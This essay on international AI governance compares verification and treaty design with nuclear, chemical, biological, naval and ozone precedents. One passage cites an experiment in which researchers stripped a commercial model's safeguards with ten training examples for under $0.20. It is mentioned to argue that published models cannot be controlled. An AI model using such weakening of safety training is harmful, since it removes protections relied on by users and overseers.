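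Agreed thresholds would make it less likely that a state crosses one without knowing it. Regular communication would help a government tell a limited act of sabotage from the start of a war. Transparency would reduce false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making a dash for dominance. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect a real dash 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none. Only about a third of their alarms would be real, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a rival that was keeping its promise. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, about 83 percent of alarms would be real.

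Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as the way to get such inspections. They argue that wary states will not agree to halt development unless someone can detect and stop violations, and will not open their data centres without a strong reason. The threat of sabotage would give them that reason and help enforce the agreement. However, saboteurs could also use an inspector's report on where a country keeps its chips to choose targets. A government that expects sabotage might therefore refuse inspection unless the agreement limits what inspectors learn or protects the sites they visit.

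Delaney recommends investing in verification whether or not one supports MAIM. Verification would help states trust a standoff based on sabotage, and they would need it just as much to enforce a negotiated pause.

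## International control of nuclear technology since 1946

Governments have tried before to agree on inspections while a dangerous technology was still new. In 1946, the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered conditionally to give them up to international control. The talks failed within months. A more modest system of inspections and promises began in 1957 and still exists. Proposals for AI borrow from both, so it matters why the first failed, how the second works, and whether governments could track chips and software as they track uranium.

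### Ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946, a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how an international body could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group, and its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb. Just over seven weeks later, the group delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

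*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, concludes that relying on a ban on atomic weapons is unrealistic and that backing it up with inspections holds no promise. Making reactor fuel involves much of the same work as making a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge what its owner intended. An agency that did no research of its own would also fall behind the technology. It might then fail to recognise new threats, a concern that Los Alamos National Laboratory mentions in its history of the report.

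The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the raw materials, run the mines, the refineries and every plant whose output could go into a bomb, and do its own research, including on weapons. Less dangerous work would stay with countries and companies, which could operate power reactors under licence. This division would provide a clear sign of violations, which deterrence by sabotage lacks. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, a national enrichment plant breaks the rules whatever its owner says it is for.

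The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no country would end up with all of them.

The Authority was to supply reactors with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants mistakenly believed nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such fuel is not technically possible. The plan would therefore have left more dangerous material in national hands than the consultants realised.

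### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His plan kept the Authority but let private companies do the mining and refining. He also demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

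Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that put disarmament first. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. At the time, only the United States had any. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

Baruch concentrated on removing the veto, although critics such as the commentator Walter Lippmann told him that it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a Security Council vote. By telling Americans that removing the veto was essential, Baruch left himself little room to compromise.

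### Who would give up what first

The order of the steps towards international control was a harder problem. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the United States would release its knowledge in stages, with the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first stage, which other governments needed in order to discuss the plan, might cut a year from a capable country's five-year bomb programme. The committee left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

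The consultants accepted that international control would speed up the end of the American monopoly, which they thought would end anyway. They wrote this in a chapter on the transition, which Atomic Archive also reproduces.

Soviet leaders had reason to see the American sequence as a trap. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, which were information the United States lacked about its scientific progress and about its uranium and thorium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could quit after the survey and lose little. Gromyko's sequence had the opposite flaw, because the United States would have given up its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not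 building any.

Some of these concessions are also harder to reverse than others. A country that stops making bombs can start again, but it cannot take back the locations of its mines and laboratories once a rival knows them. This mattered in the late 1940s, when several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. A fair exchange would have matched Soviet disclosures with American steps that were about as hard to undo. An agreement on AI would have the same problem if one side had to reveal where its data centres were while the other only paused its training runs.

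### Why better diplomacy would probably have failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. Soviet leaders would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a mortal threat. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as long as war with the Soviet Union remained possible, because the US army was too small to defend Europe. They also expected the United States to keep its lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

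Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy largely by himself. After August 1945 he committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then, both superpowers were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

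Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if circumstances had been very different, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945, if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong, or if they had not been in conflict over Europe and Asia. This is only one case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But the problem of sequence does not depend on Stalin's character, and it could recur whenever one side has the technology and the other has secrets.

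### The bargain that lasted

The UN commission dissolved in 1952. President Eisenhower then proposed a narrower body to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. It inspects facilities, promotes nuclear energy and can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it owns no mines or bomb plants. Its board has 35 members, 13 selected for their nuclear capability and 22 elected by the member states (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). In *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei concludes that partial, targeted controls may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

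The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 added a bargain between countries with and without nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries that already had them promised not to help anyone else get them. The rest promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the treaty as the product of a tacit partnership between the two rival superpowers to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

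In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, since bombs are expensive and many countries rely on American protection. But it helps a government that wants restraint to argue for it at home, because the government can point to neighbours that have accepted the same inspections.

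### How the agency keeps track of material

Nuclear inspections, called safeguards, begin with a country declaring how much nuclear material it has, where it is, and how the plants that handle it are designed. Operators then keep accounts for each area of a plant, and inspectors compare those accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 380. It should have 120 left. If inspectors find only 115, the missing five kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Somebody may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck in pipes, or the measurements may be wrong. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, so the agency also uses cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

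The agency decides which losses matter using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is eight kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An 80-kilogram error could therefore hide enough plutonium for ten bombs.

The agency also has a timeliness goal for detecting the loss of a significant quantity, traditionally one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods reflect how long it would take to turn each material into a bomb. For the most dangerous materials, however, that may take only days or weeks, so an inspection that meets the one-month goal could still come too late for other states to respond.

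### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

These methods are good at showing whether declared material is still in place, but much worse at finding material and plants that a country has never declared. Iraq exploited this gap after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret enrichment programme in other buildings at the same complex. One of their methods, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, relied on large electromagnets. Inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq could no longer keep them out.

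In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear work can decline it.

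Iraq's choice of method also matters for AI because it shows that inspectors who watch only for the most efficient route can miss a cheater who is willing to waste money and electricity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes a prediction from earlier research that people cut off from the best AI chips will look for ways to use larger numbers of worse ones.

### North Korea and Iran

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found evidence of cheating in North Korea. The country joined the NPT in 1985 and declared its plutonium in 1992, but the IAEA's samples did not match the declaration. In 1993, inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two promised reactors. The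 deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The NPT allows a member to leave with three months' notice. A country can therefore acquire civilian technology as a member, learn from it, and then leave. An agreement on advanced AI would have the same weakness if a member could receive chips or models under it and keep them after withdrawing.

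In Iran, enforcement worked for a time. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how Iranian whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, then negotiations. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, giving other states more time to respond.

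The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had been reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then exceeded the deal's limits in stages. By June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer verify where the uranium was.

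As Wasil stresses, the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish. Punishment is left to the Security Council and individual governments. This arrangement can put pressure on North Korea or Iran, but it offers much less protection against the United States, China or Russia, which have Security Council vetoes and are the countries an AI agreement would most need to bind.

### Did restraint require mutual vulnerability?

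*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, a 2025 RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the Baruch Plan with the NPT. Hatz (2025) summarises their argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, while the NPT became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and see a benefit in collective restraint.

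The timing fits mutual vulnerability as an explanation, since only the United States had the bomb in 1946 and either superpower could devastate the other by 1968. But the superpowers gave up none of their own weapons in the NPT, and their shared wish to keep West Germany and others from getting the bomb might have been enough to produce the treaty. Mutual vulnerability is a more convincing explanation for the limits on their own arsenals, which they first agreed on in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles.

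New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still has about 190 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and many members without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but most of that reduction came with the end of the Cold War.

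If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, the American lead in AI is an obstacle to an agreement. American leaders may believe, as Groves did, that they can stay ahead, and Chinese leaders may suspect that any limit would keep them in second place. Waiting for China to catch up carries its own risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Berlin and Cuban crises before they reached a balance. It is also unclear whether AI would ever produce such a balance. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas nobody can see a comparable plateau for AI.

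### Fissile material, chips, models and algorithms

Nuclear controls depend on the fact that nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. Physicists around the world know the basic science, and in August 1945 the US government published a semi-technical account of its bomb project, the Smyth Report. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. The material remained hard to make even as this knowledge spread. AI has several essential inputs, of which only computing hardware is a physical object.

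| | Fissile material | AI chips | Trained models | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to get more | Ore, and large enrichment plants or reactors | A few advanced factories | Copy a file | Learn an idea |
| What outsiders can detect | Radiation and tiny traces | Shipments, buildings and power use | Little, unless the owner publishes the model | Almost nothing |
| Does theft leave a gap in the accounts? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
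| How much is dangerous? | A fixed weight | A number that changes as algorithms improve | Depends on abilities that later training can change | No meaningful amount |

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because a missing shipment leaves a gap in the records. But as Hatz notes, chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to find once they disappear. According to Gomes, American prosecutors broke up a smuggling network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that would be some 5,000 chips, while the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands. Smuggling on this scale probably doesn't allow a country to compete at the frontier, but many such operations together might.

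Chips are also easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because a hidden stock of chips falls behind the newest ones within a few years, while plutonium remains usable for thousands of years. Better algorithms can partly offset this by getting more out of old hardware.

Better algorithms also make it hard to define a significant quantity for compute, because they reduce the amount needed for a given ability, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in 2050. The nearest existing equivalent is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with only about 10^24 calculations.

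Material accounting does not work for trained models. An inspector can account for plutonium because a kilogram that leaves one place is missing there. A thief who copies a model leaves the original behind, so an inventory shows no loss. Once a company publishes a model, it cannot recall the copies, and users can alter them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards with just ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Trusting such safeguards to hold is similar to the mistake the consultants made in 1946, when they trusted denatured fuel to stay harmless.

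AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while AI strengthens a country by degrees. The NPT could define a nuclear power as a country that had exploded a device before 1967. No comparable event would show which countries have advanced AI, so any dividing line would be arbitrary, and the countries it excluded would have reason to object.

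Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies build most AI, so they would also have to accept inspectors. A ban on chips for civilian use would disrupt far more of the economy than uranium controls did.

### What carries over to AI

These differences are serious objections to copying the IAEA for AI, but they are weaker objections to controls on large stocks of chips. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's argument that verification for AI could become about as manageable as successful nuclear verification if it concentrates on hardware and work on the methods starts early. Such verification would cover the training of the largest models, as long as that training needs very large numbers of chips, but not copies of existing models.

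Iraq's case suggests that such a system should begin with a complete record of who has which chips. Inspectors cannot easily reconstruct one after years of unrecorded sales, and checking declared data centres would reveal little about hidden ones. The Baruch Plan suggests that the first steps should require concessions from both sides. Neither lesson depends on the physics of uranium. Nor do the norm against nuclear weapons and the role of expert communities in building safeguards, which FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* describes as useful precedents for AI. Norms take fewer resources than inspections, but they offer little reassurance against a rival that would gain a great deal by secretly breaking them.

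The history is also a reason to prepare before governments ask for a plan. The shock of Hiroshima made officials consider ideas they would normally have dismissed, and the consultants had less than two months to write a plan. Their plan contained a serious technical error, and the man who presented it soon changed its terms.

Nuclear control methods will help least with AI that is dangerous but doesn't require rare equipment. For that kind of AI, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests genetic engineering as a better model.

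## Biological, chemical, naval and ozone treaties, and what analogies can show

Over the past century, governments have agreed to limit battleships, biological weapons, poison gas and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with very different results. Some of these have more in common with AI than uranium does. Research on arms control helps explain why the results differed and why rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons at all.

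### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, is incomplete. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect its bases, but inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. They need enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they have learned than keep the deal.

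A simplified version of their model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a state that arms in secret has a 20 percent chance of success in a given year. The attempt costs 1, and success would leave the state 30 better off than if there were no deal. The deal is worth 10 to the state, which loses that value if it succeeds, because the new weapons then become visible, or if its rival catches it first. Cheating brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5, so the deal must end at least half the time to remove the incentive to cheat. Success ends it 20 percent of the time, so the rival must catch at least 37.5 percent of the remaining attempts. If success were worth only 20, catching 12.5 percent of them would be enough.

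Suppose the rival's spies and satellites catch 20 percent. That is enough to make the second deal work without inspectors, but the first deal requires catching 37.5 percent. If inspections that thorough would also reveal how to defeat the country's air defences, no level of access will satisfy both sides, and they will keep arming.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. The other side would learn of any violation immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal. For AI, this holds only if the agreement itself does not slow the response. A country that has shut down its training projects might need months to restart them.

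Iraq shows that governments can misread resistance to inspections. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, and the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of Saddam's personal security. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Governments could similarly misread another state's refusal to open its data centres.

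The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections at home. They later proposed a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

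### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this problem severe. They look at how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and at how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses look alike, other states need closer inspections to detect cheating. When the technology is everywhere, inspectors see more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapon technologies and found a fairly consistent pattern:

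| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: states agreed on limits with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: states agreed on limits but relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear and chemical technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

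They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", and a technology can move in or out of it. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same rockets from the same sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, and the superpowers agreed on missile limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better spy satellites, so the cause is in dispute. Satellites, by contrast, moved into the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

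In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because an algorithm that plans deliveries can also coordinate a swarm of attack drones, and checking how a country uses it could expose the algorithm, its training data and the armed forces' plans. They therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for general-purpose models. Unlike an inspector at a nuclear power plant, an AI inspector might learn a great deal about the country's other forces. But they think governments could keep military AI recognisable by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks or by marking its software. The cartel they propose would enforce such standards.

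The case for putting AI in the dead zone is weaker than it looks in the table. AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that only improves other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and AI, as they describe it, does the same. Its place in the dead zone is a prediction based on five other cases. The theory also concerns agreements that ban military uses and allow civilian ones. A limit on all training runs above a certain size would not require inspectors to distinguish military from civilian uses, but it would sacrifice some civilian benefits, and inspectors might still see secrets.

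### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling biological agents in types or amounts that they cannot justify for peaceful purposes. It has 189 parties but no inspection body. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

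The Soviet Union joined the convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Finke cites President Boris Yeltsin's later admission as an example of a party confessing to a violation.

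States accepted a ban they couldn't check partly because they expected to lose little by it. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, judging that it did not need them when it had nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose its biological defence research and companies' trade secrets. One would expect both problems in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe regard the convention as a flawed exception that supports their theory.

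Biological weapons resemble stolen or published AI models because a small group can multiply a sample in an ordinary laboratory, much as it can copy a model. From the outside, the work looks like medical research. Training a new frontier model, by contrast, requires a huge data centre. Governments also value AI far more than they valued biological weapons in 1972, so they would have a much stronger reason to cheat on a ban without inspections.

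### Chemical weapons and the limits of inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons, requires members to destroy the ones they have, and uses inspectors to check compliance. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable amount. Because inspectors can't observe intentions, the convention also lists particular chemicals and sets thresholds for them. A country may keep no more than one tonne in total of sarin and the other chemicals on the strictest list. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is now used to make plastics, so the convention allows plants to produce it, but they must declare output above 30 tonnes a year and admit inspectors above 200 tonnes.

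The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out these inspections. It can also send inspectors to a suspected site within 12 hours of notifying the country, as Wasil describes. No member requested one of these "challenge inspections" in the convention's first 25 years.

States accepted these inspections because chemical weapons have few military uses, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. Commercial secrets were the greater worry, and Vaynman and Volpe report that industry pressed for limits on the inspections. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

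Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after it joined. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Syria did not invite inspectors to look for what remained until a new government took over after Bashar al-Assad's fell in December 2024.

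Action against Russia itself went less far. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and imposed sanctions in response. Russia had already failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023. But Wasil wrote in November 2024 that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into the allegations.

Wasil concludes that no one should expect constant compliance with an AI agreement either, and that the agreement needs to last only until researchers learn how to control advanced AI. This is reasonable if violations are small. But a single successful violation of an AI agreement might give a state lasting power over its rivals, which poison gas did not give Syria or Russia.

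The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent for inspecting private companies that make dual-use goods. Its limits on chemical quantities are harder to copy for AI. Industry has no civilian need for large amounts of sarin, so a strict limit costs it almost nothing, but AI companies most want to sell their most capable models.

### Battleships that no one could hide

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets of large warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

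The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about one. Spies might miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but this would make little difference. Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces between the wars but failed to agree. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, so spying was not enough to verify compliance. Britain opposed inspections because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. Coe and Vaynman report that Britain feared France would then stop trusting the British promise of protection.

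The Washington Naval Treaty held back battleship building for more than a decade, but navies competed over cruisers instead. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and governments closed this gap only in 1930. Japan had accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands. But Japanese naval leaders came to resent this lower limit. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

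The largest data centres, like battleships, are expensive and hard to hide, but companies can build them much faster. Finke puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months and the fastest expansion so far at about four months. Satellite images also don't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Just as the limit on battleships shifted competition elsewhere, a limit on training compute might shift it to better algorithms or to running existing models on more chips. A ratio that fixed China's share below America's could cause the same resentment in Beijing as the naval ratio did in Tokyo.

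### Trade bans and money for the ozone layer

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to study the ozone layer but set no binding limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and later amendments turned the cuts into a nearly complete phase-out. Members also stopped trading the restricted chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund set up in the early 1990s helped them pay for the switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

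Countries report their own production and trade, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018, researchers announced that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

The Montreal Protocol succeeded under favourable conditions. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and they were able to develop substitutes. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its own emissions even if other countries did nothing, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. Ozone also had little to do with military power. A country that cheated got cheaper insulating foam but no power over its neighbours, and inspections carried little risk of exposing military secrets.

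The AI industry is similarly concentrated, at least in chips, and many countries will want a share of the benefits before they accept limits. But companies have no safe substitute for advanced AI to sell instead, and air measurements cannot reveal a secret training run. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules and fund therefore seem more useful for bringing other countries into an agreement that the United States and China already support than for getting those two to sign.

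### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Writers on AI compare it with nuclear technology especially often. Hatz reviews 43 such works and sorts them by subject: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety rules within countries. The works on safety rules are the newest and are rather optimistic. They borrow from nuclear power regulation, for example the principle that a developer must show that certain risks are below a set limit.

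Hatz argues that an analogy can teach something even if the two technologies are not very similar. It can supply concepts, as mutual assured destruction did for MAIM, and it can supply warnings. Toby Ord, whose work she covers, points to the Soviet spies in the wartime bomb project to argue that a leading AI project could not keep its main ideas secret for long, and so should not leave safety research until the last moment. American officials seriously proposed giving up the bomb in 1946, which makes it easier to discuss equally ambitious plans for AI. Working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI can also teach us something about AI.

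Hatz's account of how scholars use the nuclear analogy is convincing, but it doesn't show that they use it well. Hatz included only works that explicitly draw on the nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so writers who considered the comparison useless were less likely to qualify.

The critics she cites object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private firms develop it, it changes quickly, and software is hard to detect. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. Another objection, which applies to any historical lesson, is that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise.

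How much these objections matter depends on what one wants to borrow from these treaties. AI's general-purpose nature is a strong objection to banning it but a weaker one to limiting the few largest training runs. The role of private firms is less of an obstacle than the nuclear comparison suggests, because private companies also made CFCs, and OPCW inspectors visit private chemical plants. Governments also don't always need certainty about a danger before they act. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. However, they could do so partly because acting was fairly cheap, and strict limits on AI would not be.

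### A test for any analogy

If both similarities and differences can make an analogy useful, it is hard to say when an analogy is bad. A reader can test an analogy by identifying the mechanism that produced the result in the original case, listing the conditions that mechanism needed, and checking whether they hold for the AI rule under discussion.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban encouraged countries to join by making it worse to stay out. For this to work, members had to control something that outsiders wanted and couldn't get elsewhere, and customs officers had to be able to stop smuggling. An AI agreement with a similar ban on advanced chips would roughly meet these conditions for most countries, as long as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea acted together. It would meet them less well for China, which is building its own chip industry. The ban would put little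 pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

The same test applies to the sensor at the missile factory, which worked because it could measure a difference between banned and permitted missiles without revealing anything else. Whether a forbidden training run differs in a similar way from permitted work on the same chips is an engineering question, which we can't answer by studying past treaties.

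## Bodies that assess, convene and warn

Many international bodies assess evidence, bring officials together or pass on warnings, but don't impose limits. A state can take part without opening its data centres, whereas a limit on training runs needs inspectors or sensors to check compliance. Most of what governments have set up for AI so far is of this kind. These bodies can't compel anyone, but they can change what one government believes about another, which matters because mistaken beliefs can start a war that neither side wants.

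### What an international body can do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups eight functions into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI, and an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and models they need for safety work.

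*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus, coordination of regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits. The United States and China have chosen to begin with emergency response, although it has no direct counterpart among the eight functions that Ho and colleagues list.

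In 2023, Ho and colleagues found existing efforts for only three of their functions: building consensus, setting standards and controlling inputs such as chips. Governments have added to these since then, though unevenly:

| Function | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assess the science | The International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel |
| Discuss policy | A UN dialogue, a series of summits, and clubs such as the G7 |
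| Set standards | Voluntary technical standards, and joint work on testing by national institutes |
| Monitor compliance | The European Union within its own market, but no worldwide body |
| Control inputs | Export controls, which each government runs for itself |
| Respond to emergencies | A US-China incident channel, agreed in September 2026 |
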